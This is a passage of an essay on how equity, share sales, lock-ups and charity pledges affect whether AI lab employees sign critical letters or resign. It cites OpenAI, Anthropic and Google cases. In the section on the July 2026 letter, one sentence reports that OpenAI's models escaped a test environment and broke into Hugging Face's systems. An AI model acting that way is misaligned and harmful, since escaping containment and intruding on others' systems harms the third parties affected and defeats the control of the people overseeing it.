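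The same problem arises with the current and former employees who publicly accused OpenAI of recklessness that June. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found few specific allegations and suggested that agreements the employees had signed might explain this. Some were ordinary confidentiality agreements, which would have kept them from revealing details even if they had owned no equity.

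Some people spoke out while the old terms were still in force. Jan Leike, who had led the long-term risk team with Sutskever, wrote on 17 May that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But he had only just resigned and may not have signed the exit papers. The company released former staff from their promises six days later.

Mowshowitz thinks the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 might have succeeded if former employees had been free to describe their experiences with him. The cancellation provision was already in place, and their accounts might have supplied some of the detail missing from the board's vague statement. But current employees would still have feared that OpenAI was about to collapse, and their threat to leave put the most pressure on the directors.

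## How the timing of cash affects collective action by staff

A former employee who criticises a lab alone risks only their own chance to sell shares. When most of the staff act together, as they did at OpenAI in November 2023, they can change who runs the company and how much everyone's shares are worth. Each employee still decides individually whether to join, and may decide differently the week before a tender offer pays out than the week after.

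### One employee's decision

Suppose employees circulate an open letter that makes a demand of management. Someone deciding whether to sign can weigh the likely change in the value of their unsold shares, the risk that the company will shut them out of a sale, and the good the letter may do:

gain from signing = effect on the odds × (change in share value + good done) − chance of exclusion × cost of exclusion

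The "effect on the odds" is how much one signature raises the chance that the letter succeeds. The "good done" is the most the employee would pay to see it succeed. That is a crude way to measure a moral conviction, but it puts everything in dollars.

The engineer in the earlier example had a grant worth $16.4 million in late 2024 and could sell $10 million of it. Assume that the letter's success would cut OpenAI's valuation by 20%, that one signature raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and that the company bars one signer in a hundred from selling. Assume also that shares are worth 30% less to someone who cannot sell them. Only the 30% figure is based on any research. All dollar amounts are before tax.

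| | Just before the sale | Just after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Unsold equity | $16.4 million | $6.4 million |
| Loss if the letter succeeds | $3.28 million | $1.28 million |
| One signature's part in that loss | $3,280 | $1,280 |
| Expected cost of exclusion | $30,000 | $19,200 |
| Total financial cost of signing | $33,280 | $20,480 |

Before the sale, the engineer would sign only if they valued the letter's success at more than about $33 million. After it, about $20 million would be enough, though their opinion of the letter may not have changed.

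But if success would raise the valuation by 20% and management doesn't want to punish anyone, signing is worth $3,280 to the engineer before the sale and $1,280 after it. Even someone indifferent to the letter's aim would have a slight financial reason to sign. If the letter would also save a sale that was about to collapse, it would turn $10 million of shares into cash, and signing would be worth roughly $3,000 more.

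These amounts are tiny for someone with $16.4 million at stake. The $3,280 is about three days' pay on a $300,000 salary. Everyone with shares gains or loses from the result whether or not they sign, and one signature rarely decides it. An employee can therefore leave the signing to colleagues and still benefit, which economists call free riding. One signature also does little for the letter's aim, which weakens the moral motive to sign.

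Only the signer bears the risk of exclusion, which makes up nine-tenths of the cost of signing before the sale. On these assumptions, a company's control over who may sell discourages dissent far more than the share price does. Without the risk of exclusion, the engineer would need to value success at only $3.28 million before the sale and $1.28 million after it.

Counting in dollars also understates the effect of the cash. An engineer with $200,000 in savings would have only that if OpenAI collapsed the day before the sale, but about $8.2 million after capital gains tax if it collapsed the day after. That money makes it easier to risk the rest of their equity, or to resign and give up the unvested part.

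Employees who want to criticise the company can wait a few weeks until the buyers have paid, but those who want to save a pending sale have to act before it closes. If equity drives staff behaviour, employees should be most willing to defend the company before a sale and most willing to criticise it or leave afterwards.

### Why a shared date can move many people at once

The chance of exclusion depends on how many others sign, because a company can bar ten people from a sale much more easily than 700. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied decisions in which the risks and benefits of acting depend on how many others act. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others they would have to see join before joining themselves. In a strike, for example, he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it,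 because being one of a few strikers is riskier when your job is insecure. An employee waiting for a payout has a similar reason to hold back until others sign.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold for how many others must riot before they join. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, then the next, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot stops at one person, although the two crowds are almost identical.

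In general, the share of people acting at the next step equals the share whose thresholds are no higher than the share acting now. Granovetter writes this as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r is the share acting and F(x) is the share of people with thresholds of x or less. The process stops when r = F(r).

A tender offer can shift many employees' thresholds on the same day. Suppose 100 employees are considering a critical letter, and the number of colleagues each needs to see sign first runs from 10 to 109. Nobody will go first, and ten of them would refuse even if everyone else had signed. The sale then pays them all and lowers every threshold by 10. The thresholds now run from 0 to 99, so each signature prompts the next until all 100 employees have signed.

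If the same people sold on different dates, the letter could stall. Suppose every second person, in order of threshold, has sold so far. The sellers' thresholds are now 0, 2, 4 and so on, while everyone else still has a threshold of at least 11. The employee with a threshold of 0 signs, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the letter stays at one name. Everyone would sign once they had all sold, but by then the occasion for the letter might have passed.

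A pending share sale can unite staff in defence of the company, because all eligible holders would lose a payout at the same time if it fell through. Recruits with nothing to sell do not have this incentive.

Real staff are unlikely to be so sensitive to one missing person. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out that a group with a strong interest in acting can fail because nobody goes first, while a much less interested group with thresholds from 0 to 99 mobilises completely. But they also found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the result less sensitive to small differences between groups. A few people who sign on impulse can bring the total up to the number that others were waiting for.

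Employees also need to know what their colleagues are doing. Early in 2026, Google and OpenAI staff wrote an open letter against government pressure on AI companies to relax their limits on military use. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they argued that the pressure "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They published the letter partly to make their positions known to one another.

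### Stock options and whistle-blowers

An employee who exposes an accounting fraud may need no co-signers. Their decision could change the odds of the outcome by close to 100%, so the share price should weigh on them much more heavily than on one signer among many. In the example, an engineer who could cut OpenAI's valuation by 20% alone would bear the full $3.28 million loss by acting before the sale.

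*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines companies that broke financial reporting rules. These companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting than they did in other years, and more than comparable companies did. Those that granted the most were also more likely to avoid whistle-blowing allegations. Yearly grants averaged 2.44% of shares outstanding at offenders that avoided whistle-blowing and 1.37% at those that did not (Posner, 2016).

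This study is the closest evidence on whether equity keeps employees quiet, and its results are in the direction the model predicts. In a discussion of the study, Sloan (2016) called the evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects. For example, fast-growing companies might grant more options and also have happier employees, without the options keeping anyone quiet. The study also concerns fraud, which is usually illegal, whereas lab employees often want to warn about risks that no law covers.

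### The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), asking AI companies to let employees speak publicly about risks. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and for companies not to punish critics "by hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording would cover excluding critics from a tender offer, which OpenAI had not yet ruled out.

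TIME reported that eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees signed anonymously, while five of the seven former employees gave their names. Current staff had more to lose, as the model would suggest, but that included their jobs, so their anonymity doesn't show how much of their fear was about equity. The former employees could also have lost access to share sales, and most of them accepted that risk.

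Neel Nanda was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name. He worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company's shares trade on a stock exchange, so his employer did not control the market for his stock the way OpenAI did for its employees. This may not have influenced his decision.

The letter appeared about four months after OpenAI's $86 billion share sale closed, which fits the idea that cash makes it easier for staff to dissent. But the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, which broke out in May, is a more obvious trigger. It's also unclear whether any signers sold shares in that sale.

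Signing anonymously was safer than signing by name but did less to encourage others to sign. A hesitant OpenAI employee could see that four colleagues had signed but could not tell whether they were respected researchers or people about to resign. Four signers were also very few at a company that had more than 2,000 employees by the end of that year.

Former employees later challenged OpenAI's finances more directly when they joined an open letter, reported by Fortune, urging regulators to stop the company's planned restructuring because it would end the nonprofit's control. The restructuring was to replace staff's profit participation units with ordinary stock, so any signers who still held units were opposing a change that could have made them richer.

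### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026

More than a thousand lab employees signed a letter on 28 July 2026 asking the US government to help develop tools for pacing the development of AI. They wanted the option of slowing down later but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

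SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, about 86% of the 1,324 that Willison (2026) reported by early August. The organisers had therefore almost certainly collected many names in advance, which means early signers do not have to stand alone in public while they wait for others.

Signing was also safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed the letter. Both companies endorsed it within about a day, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. Anthropic could hardly bar an engineer from a sale for signing the same letter as its chief executive.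 In the model, the cost of exclusion, previously by far the largest item, drops to almost nothing.

Signers also had little reason to worry about the share price. Suppose an employee with $10 million of stock thought the letter had a 1% chance of causing a slowdown, and that a slowdown would cut the company's value by a third. The employee's expected loss from the letter would be about $33,000, or about $29 for each of the 1,134 signatures.

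Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Axios describes a prisoner's dilemma in which a lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. A slowdown that bound every lab would reduce growth, but it might also save the labs money on computing and protect the leaders from newcomers. Staff at a leading lab could reasonably have expected their shares to do better under a common slowdown than if their employer slowed down alone.

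Both labs were preparing to go public at the time and had filed draft papers in June. Anyone who thought that talk of uncontrollable AI would put off investors had a good reason to keep quiet that summer. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signers made that day, lists 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, so several hundred people at each lab either did not expect investors to be put off or did not mind.

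Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, compared the signatures that evening with each company's workforce on LinkedIn. His percentages are rough because LinkedIn profiles can be out of date.

| Company | Signers | Share of workforce | How staff could sell shares in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Tender offer closed in April |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Buyback not reported complete until August |
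| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | On the stock exchange |

Google's staff signed at about a fifth of the rate of Anthropic's staff, even though they could sell their vested shares on any trading day and Google has large businesses besides AI. If illiquid equity had kept people from signing, Google's staff should have signed at the highest rate.

Anthropic's staff signed the letter more often than OpenAI's, which seems to fit the theory better. *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had already received their cash. OpenAI's staff were probably still waiting for theirs. *IPO前再套现* (李), a Chinese report that relays CNBC, says their sale had been in preparation since March. But only about a fifth of Anthropic's workforce had been there long enough to sell in April. Anthropic also has a reputation as the more cautious company and presumably attracts people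 who worry about AI, and its chief executive signed the letter too. The cash is therefore not needed to explain the difference.

The proportion of anonymous signers fell from 46% (6 of 13) in 2024 to 24% (267 of 1,134). Some of the 267 worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose management supported the letter, so they may have worried more about public attention than about their employer.

Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals want from what a crowd does. The 2026 letter drew almost ninety times as many signers as the 2024 letter, but lab employees' worry about AI had not necessarily grown in proportion. The 2026 letter made a milder request, its organisers gathered names before publishing, and the employers approved.

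### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July letter under his own name, resigned publicly six weeks later. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

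Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and his equity would only start to vest at six months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The size of his grant is not public. If it was $2 million and vested evenly over four years, he would have received $250,000 of stock in a company that was about to list by staying two more months.

An employee who cared mainly about money would have waited. Coxon told Axios that his breaking point was the combination of models becoming harder to monitor and growing pressure to win. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared that it would have to. Someone who thinks the danger is that urgent may be reluctant to wait two months.

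He may also have had more influence because he left early. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios, and few people who resign after their stock has vested could say that. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. One resignation can evidently get far more attention than one signature among 1,134, so he may have affected the odds much more than a signer did.

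Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, his former employer, and would have lost money on it if his warning had hurt the value of every lab. OpenAI had bought stock from former employees a month earlier, but it is not known whether he sold any. If he did, the cash may have made it easier for him to give up his Anthropic grant.

His case shows that unvested equity does not stop everyone from leaving. It gives little indication of how many others stay because of it, since people who stay for the money rarely say so.

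### Departures after share sales

If cash makes leaving easier, resignations should rise after a sale closes. By mid-February 2024, OpenAI had completed a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that by August, only about 16 of the roughly 30 employees who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. He saw no coordination among those who left and thought they were giving up individually.

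Some of the researchers who left may have found it easier to leave because they had just sold shares. But OpenAI was also shifting its emphasis from their kind of research to products, which would have given them a reason to go anyway. Other OpenAI teams could sell in the same tender offer. If those teams did not shrink at a similar rate, cash alone cannot explain the departures, but there is no public figure for how much they shrank.

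OpenAI lost another group of senior people around the time of its $7 billion buyback in August 2026. Brad Lightcap, its longtime chief operating officer, announced that month that he was leaving, and Fortune (2026) said it was possible, "if not probable", that he had profited handsomely from the buyback. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the recent changes mainly to strategy, and one of its sources said the company was overdue to clear out underperforming leaders.

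The buyback probably doesn't explain several of the other exits. Fidji Simo, the company's second-in-command, had stepped down in July for health reasons. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had each been at OpenAI for less than a year, so neither could have sold any shares if the company still required a two-year wait. Dresser may have forfeited substantial compensation by leaving, according to TechCentral.ie (2026).

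At Anthropic, by contrast, staff had a chance to sell shares in April 2026, yet the company still had a very low departure rate when it listed in November, according to Andrew Benson. His firm, Hill.com, tracks shares in private companies. Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*, which cites CNN for his comments, reports that Benson thought people stayed because they knew how much money they would miss by leaving. The sale gave employees cash, but the rising share price also gave them more to lose by leaving.

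Palazzolo raised the question again in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day of the listing, when it was too early to answer it.

No published data separates the effect of cash from the other reasons people leave a lab, but OpenAI's own records might. Under the two-year rule, people who received equity in the last two months of 2022 could sell in late 2024, while those who received it in the first two months of 2023 had to wait until October 2025. The two groups did similar jobs under the same managers, so a difference in how many resigned between those two dates would be good evidence of the cash's effect. Each group may have had only a few dozen people, though, so a small effect would be hard to detect.

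## Pledging shares to charity

Employees can also reduce their stake in a lab by giving shares away. About half of Anthropic's staff have promised some of their equity to charity, and the company adds shares of its own. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock when the company listed, roughly a tenth of the $232 billion that staff reportedly held.

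Once a donor gives shares to a charity, any rise in their price benefits the charity instead of the donor. A donor who cares about the charity's work may still want the price to rise.

### How a gift of private shares works

Private companies control gifts of their shares as tightly as sales, so staff usually have to wait for a donation round, a window in which the company lets them give equity to charity. The employee chooses how many shares to give and to which charity, and the company then records the charity as the new owner. The company doesn't need to find investors because nobody is buying the shares.

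Many charities are not set up to hold shares in a private company, so donors often use a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity that specialises in such gifts. That charity owns the donated shares, sells them when it can, and makes grants to other charities on the donor's advice. The donor cannot take the gift back. Anthropic works with several providers of these funds, including Daffy, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL.

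American donors who give shares they have held for more than a year avoid capital gains tax on the shares' growth and can usually deduct the full market value from their taxable income. If an employee has $1 million of shares that cost almost nothing, selling them first would leave $800,000 to give after federal tax at 20%, while donating them directly would give the charity the full $1 million.

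Donors can normally deduct such gifts only up to 30% of their income each year, but can carry any excess forward for five more years. An engineer with a $1 million deduction and no income beyond a $300,000 salary could deduct $90,000 a year, or $540,000 over six years, and would lose the remaining $460,000. If the engineer also sold $10 million of shares in the year of the gift, the limit would rise to about $3.1 million, and they could use the whole deduction at once, saving roughly $200,000 in federal tax. Staff therefore benefit most from a donation round in a year when they can also sell shares.

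A gift is final once the charity owns the shares. Until then, the donor has only made a promise, which is not tax-deductible. American courts differ on when they will enforce a promise to charity, but they are more likely to enforce one that someone else has relied on, for example by making a matching donation.

### Anthropic's matching scheme

Mint reports that Anthropic employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to 50% of their vested shares, and the company gives three shares for each one pledged. Later hires can pledge up to 25%, and the company gives one share for each.

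The table shows the most that two employees could pledge if each had 100,000 vested shares, at the listing price of $83.

| | Hired before 17 May 2024 | Hired later |
|---|---|---|
| Vested shares | $8.3 million | $8.3 million |
| Pledge | $4.15 million | $2.08 million |
| Company match | $12.45 million | $2.08 million |
| Total for charity | $16.6 million | $4.15 million |
| Shares the employee keeps | $4.15 million | $6.23 million |

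The early employee can keep half their holding and still direct twice its full value to charity. Selling the pledged shares would have left them about $3.3 million after capital gains tax, so each dollar they give up sends $5 to charity. The later hire's gift sends $2.50 for each dollar given up, and few other ways of giving send as much per dollar as either gift.

The match also gives some employees another reason to stay, because the limit is a percentage of vested shares and rises as more of a grant vests. For every $100,000 of stock that vests, an early employee can direct another $200,000 to charity, and a later hire can direct another $50,000. Someone who has doubts about the lab's work but wants to give as much as possible could reasonably decide to stay another year.

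TechCrunch estimated that the $23 billion of pledges would draw about $53 billion in matching shares. If the company matches every pledge in full, about $15 billion of the pledges come from people on three-to-one terms and $8 billion from people on one-to-one terms. Early staff, a small minority of the workforce, therefore account for about two-thirds of the pledges.

Anthropic's other shareholders bear the cost of the match. At the $95 share price that TechCrunch used, $53 billion is about 3% of the company. Gulf News notes that the expense does not reduce Anthropic's reported adjusted profit, which excludes non-cash charitable contributions and stock compensation.

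The company gives the match in Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these have the same economic rights as the shares the public can buy but generally carry no vote. They usually convert into voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A charity that keeps its matching shares therefore gains when the price rises but generally has no say in how the lab is run.

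### The founders' pledges and the company's own fund

Canelakes reports that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but that the registration statement describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients.

The pledges have grown in value with the company. In January, Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion, which would have made the seven pledges worth about $21 billion in total. At the November listing price, the pledges were worth $112 billion, though the founders had not promised a larger share of their wealth.

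Even if the founders keep their promise, they will still have a lot of money in the company. The remaining 20% was worth about $28 billion at the listing price, or $4 billion each on average. They would also keep their majority of the votes on most matters.

The record of other billionaires gives some reason for doubt. Members of the Giving Pledge promise to donate at least half their wealth over their lifetimes. Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025) cites an Institute for Policy Studies finding that the original American members' combined wealth had grown 283% in 15 years. Much of their giving went to private foundations rather than directly to working charities. Members can still keep their promise later, but charities cannot plan around money that might not arrive for decades.

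Anthropic has given 5% of its shares to the Public Benefit Fund, which it wholly owns, and has announced no timetable for giving the money away. The board may add another 2% of Anthropic for each 50% rise in value above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price, which would make the first addition possible at about $124.50 a share.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports the company's estimate that the fund, the founders' pledges and the staff scheme together amount to roughly 20% of its shares. The founders' pledges, which are not binding, were about 7.5% of the company at the listing price, more than a third of that total.

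### OpenAI's donation rounds

OpenAI held donation rounds in 2021 and 2022 and then stopped for three years. In June 2024, CNBC reported that, according to internal messages, future rounds would probably be open "to active employees only" and were "not guaranteed to happen". OpenAI gave current and former staff equal access to its tender offers that month, but the new policy did not mention donations. Former employees could then sell shares to SoftBank but had no guarantee that they could donate any to charity.

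Staff expected a donation round soon after the SoftBank sale of late 2024, but OpenAI put it on hold indefinitely. Employees complained in Slack threads and at staff meetings, partly because OpenAI had used the chance to donate equity as a recruiting tool, according to *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* (Field, 2025).

The round finally opened in November 2025, after OpenAI had completed its restructuring, and included former employees. The company strongly recommended that people consult a tax or financial adviser, but gave them much less time to decide than the twenty business days then required for a tender offer. Some people found it hard to take part.

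Others had fewer shares left to give because they had not known that a round was coming. Staff could sell for about $430 a unit in October, and a source told Field that a month later the fair market value was about $483. Suppose an employee sold $1 million of units in October to give the money to charity, and kept $800,000 after capital gains tax. The same units would have been worth about $1.12 million to the charity in November, 40% more than the $800,000.

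The timing helped people who still had shares to give, because the October sale fell in the same tax year. Reports on the round mention no company match.

### How a pledge changes the donor's stake

A simple formula shows when a pledge weakens the tie between an employee and the share price:

stake = shares kept + weight on charity × (1 + match) × shares pledged

The "weight on charity" is how much the employee values a dollar going to their chosen charity compared with a dollar of their own. The "match" is the number of shares the company adds for each one pledged. The formula assumes the gift is binding and the charity still holds the shares.

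Before the pledge, the early employee in the example had 100,000 shares, so a $10 rise in the share price was worth $1 million to them. After they pledge half, the same rise gives them $500,000 and the charity $2 million. If they value charity dollars half as much as their own, the rise is now worth the equivalent of $1.5 million to them, so the pledge has strengthened their interest in a higher share price.

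A binding gift with a three-to-one match strengthens the tie to the share price for anyone who values a charity dollar at more than 25 cents of their own money. With a one-to-one match, the threshold is 50 cents. An unmatched gift weakens the tie for anyone who values a dollar of their own more than a dollar for the charity. An unmatched gift at OpenAI would therefore weaken the tie much more reliably than a matched one at Anthropic.

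Giving shares to charity changes an employee's interest in a higher share price but doesn't remove it. An employee who has given away half their shares can't spend that half on a house, and loses less personal wealth if they criticise the lab and the price falls. But they may find the charitable interest harder to recognise as a bias, because wanting more money for malaria nets or AI safety research doesn't feel selfish.

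Someone who cares enough about AI safety to give up half their shares should also care about what the lab does, which could matter far more than any grant. If they believed that slowing down would make a catastrophe much less likely, a smaller donation would matter little by comparison. This argument is good for people with firm views about the danger, but weaker for people who are unsure, because the effect of slowing down is much harder to calculate than the value of the gift.

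A revocable pledge changes much less, because the donor can still keep the shares and so has the same private interest in their price as before.

### Charities that depend on a lab's share price

TechCrunch valued Anthropic's fund, the staff pledges and the match at a total of $156 billion on the day of the listing, based on a price of $95 a share. The same calculation gave $144 billion at the close two trading days later. The $12 billion difference is more than Coefficient Giving, one of the main funders of AI safety work, has directed to all its causes since 2014.

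Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, set up Coefficient Giving. KSL reports that, according to a spokesperson, the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. This answers the charge that they might fund AI safety in ways that benefit their own investment. But the nonprofit would still gain from a higher share price. The couple have not named it, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it has sold the shares or whom it supports.

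A safety charity that holds donated shares could itself have a conflict of interest. If it held $20 million of Anthropic stock and published a finding that lowered the price by 5%, it would lose $1 million. It could avoid that loss by selling the shares as soon as it received them, or by accepting only cash from a donor-advised fund. But its next grant might still come from Anthropic employees, whose wealth would have fallen and who might resent the finding.

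Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists, who try to direct donations to where they do the most good, have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. One of the movement's main backers, Sam Bankman-Fried, had gone to prison for fraud. Shorb expects midsize donors to play an outsize role. Having many donors protects a charity if one withdraws, but a charity with fifty donors at Anthropic still depends on the company's share price.

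If the labs' valuations rise because their systems are becoming more powerful, pledged shares could provide more money for AI safety work as the need for it grows. But a serious accident could make that work more urgent while lowering the shares' value.

The charities and advisers in the Associated Press report worried mostly about how much money would arrive and when, rather than their independence. A widely read estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put intended giving from leading AI firms at $37 billion a year or more. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier generations, though he thinks few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, warned that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

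Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, is more optimistic and says people in AI are already giving. He has a commercial interest in encouraging such donations because his company handles them. Money in a donor-advised fund can sit there for years, because the law sets no annual minimum for grants. Alexander Berger, who leads Coefficient Giving, has said that his organisation wants to spend faster in response to the expected money, but that there is plenty of room for other funders.

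Selling donated shares quickly and holding the proceeds in cash would protect charities from later falls in the price. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so the charities they have chosen cannot yet do this.

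## What changes when a lab's shares are listed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Employees can now sell to the public instead of waiting for a tender offer, but most of their shares are still under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after the listing. Anthropic has also adopted unusually strict rules for staff who want to sell later.

### The first weeks of trading

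Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50, 34% above the $83 offer price, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed that day at just over $97.

Within a week the shares were trading below the offer price. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives a low of $73.85 on 25 November, and the German market report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) gives a closing price of $126 on 4 December. The table shows what these prices meant for an employee with 100,000 shares.

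| Date | Share price | Value of 100,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $8.3 million |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $11.2 million |
| 19 November, close | About $97 | $9.7 million |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | $8.8 million |
| 25 November, lowest price | $73.85 | $7.4 million |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 | $9.2 million |
| 4 December, close | $126.00 | $12.6 million |

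The share price swung partly because few shares were available to trade. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) calculates that the offering covered about 8.4% of the company's outstanding shares. AI stocks were also falling around the world that week, and Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that investors feared a wave of sales by employees and directors.

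The lock-up terms offer a rough check on the estimate that staff held $232 billion of equity at the listing. Current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their locked-up shares on the first day. MarketWatch puts that at no more than 315 million shares, so the whole group held about 3.15 billion, worth $261 billion at the offer price. That makes $232 billion for current employees alone plausible. Both figures are estimates, and it is unclear how much unvested equity either includes. The same 3.15 billion shares were worth about $233 billion at the November low and $397 billion on 4 December.

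### When staff and founders may sell

Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. They can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its first results as a listed company, according to Mint, citing Business Insider. The first-day allowance was worth up to $30.6 billion at the closing price, more than six times what holders sold in the April tender. Some staff had kept shares in April ahead of the listing, according to a Bloomberg headline reposted by Ben's Bites. They could now get almost four times the April price. The number of shares staff sold on the first day is not yet known.

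The lock-up also releases other holders' shares in stages. The table shows the maximum that could become eligible for sale at each stage, which may be far more than holders choose to sell.

| Date | Maximum shares released |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million |
| 15 December | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January | 353 million |
| 2 February | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion |
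| Five dates, 13 to 69 days after those results | 474 million each |
| Second full trading day after first-quarter results, or 17 May 2027 if earlier | 3 billion |
| Ten further dates between then and the third-quarter results | 449 million to 562 million each |
| Second full trading day after third-quarter results, or 18 November 2027 if earlier | 1.9 billion |

The amounts up to the annual results come from MarketWatch, which used the final prospectus. The later ones come from Financial Express, which used the preliminary prospectus, written when Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares instead of 980 million. For the early dates, the two prospectuses differ by little more than 1%. The preliminary schedule also adds up to about 15.5 billion shares, the same total MarketWatch gives from the final prospectus, so the later terms probably changed little.

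Press accounts differ on who can sell between December and February. Financial Express describes the first 76 days as a single window for staff and certain other shareholders. Gulf News says the December release is for investors who hold less than 0.5% of the company, and Mint lists no dates when employees can sell between the first day and the annual results. Mint's version fits the numbers well. If staff and the others in their group hold 3.15 billion shares, their 35% comes to 1.1 billion, which would be most of the 1.7 billion due for release after the results.

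Gulf News also reports that about 22% of the locked-up shares could be free to sell by early May 2027. That figure seems to leave out the five releases of up to 474 million shares. With those included, the total is about 37%.

The seven co-founders must wait longest. Most of their shares stay locked up until the third-quarter results of 2027 or 365 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first. They may transfer up to 29% from the spring, after the first-quarter results or on the 180th day. Dario Amodei held about 245 million shares in September, including some stock options, according to Financial Express. His 29% would be about 71 million shares, worth $9 billion at the price on 4 December.

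The founders could also sell in the offering itself, in which existing shareholders sold 23.65 million shares for about $2 billion. Anthropic had been planning such a sale since at least August, when it was considering longer lock-ups than usual, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic considers letting shareholders sell in IPO, reports The Information*.

### Selling through a trading plan

Once employees have had their two chances to sell, most of them will need a 10b5-1 plan, which sets out in writing the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale in advance. Lab staff often know things that investors do not, such as how well an unreleased model performs. Someone who commits to a sale months ahead cannot base it on what they learn in the meantime.

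Listed technology companies normally require only senior people to use such plans. They stop other employees from trading at certain times, usually before reporting results, and let them sell freely the rest of the year. Teresa Greenip of the wealth manager Aspiriant, who advises Anthropic employees, told Business Insider that the stricter rule could make it easier for Anthropic's executives to discuss sensitive information with staff.

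Employees can set up a plan to sell shares only in a five-day window around each set of quarterly results. American rules require at least 30 days between setting up a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many staff. An employee who decides to sell just after a window closes could wait three months for the next one and another two months for the cash. That is shorter than the roughly ten months between OpenAI's recent tender offers, but much too slow for someone who needs the money to buy a house they have just found.

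Suppose an employee has 100,000 vested shares at the listing, sells 10,000 on the first day at $97, and sells another 35,000 after the annual results. In the spring they set up a plan to sell half of the rest in July, after the lock-up on those shares ends. The table compares later share prices of $75, close to the November low, and $125, close to the price on 4 December. All amounts are before tax and any exercise cost.

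| After the sale in | Total cash at $75 | Unsold shares at $75 | Total cash at $125 | Unsold shares at $125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | $0.97 million | $6.75 million | $0.97 million | $11.25 million |
| Early 2027, after results | $3.60 million | $4.13 million | $5.35 million | $6.88 million |
| July 2027, under the plan | $5.66 million | $2.06 million | $8.78 million | $3.44 million |

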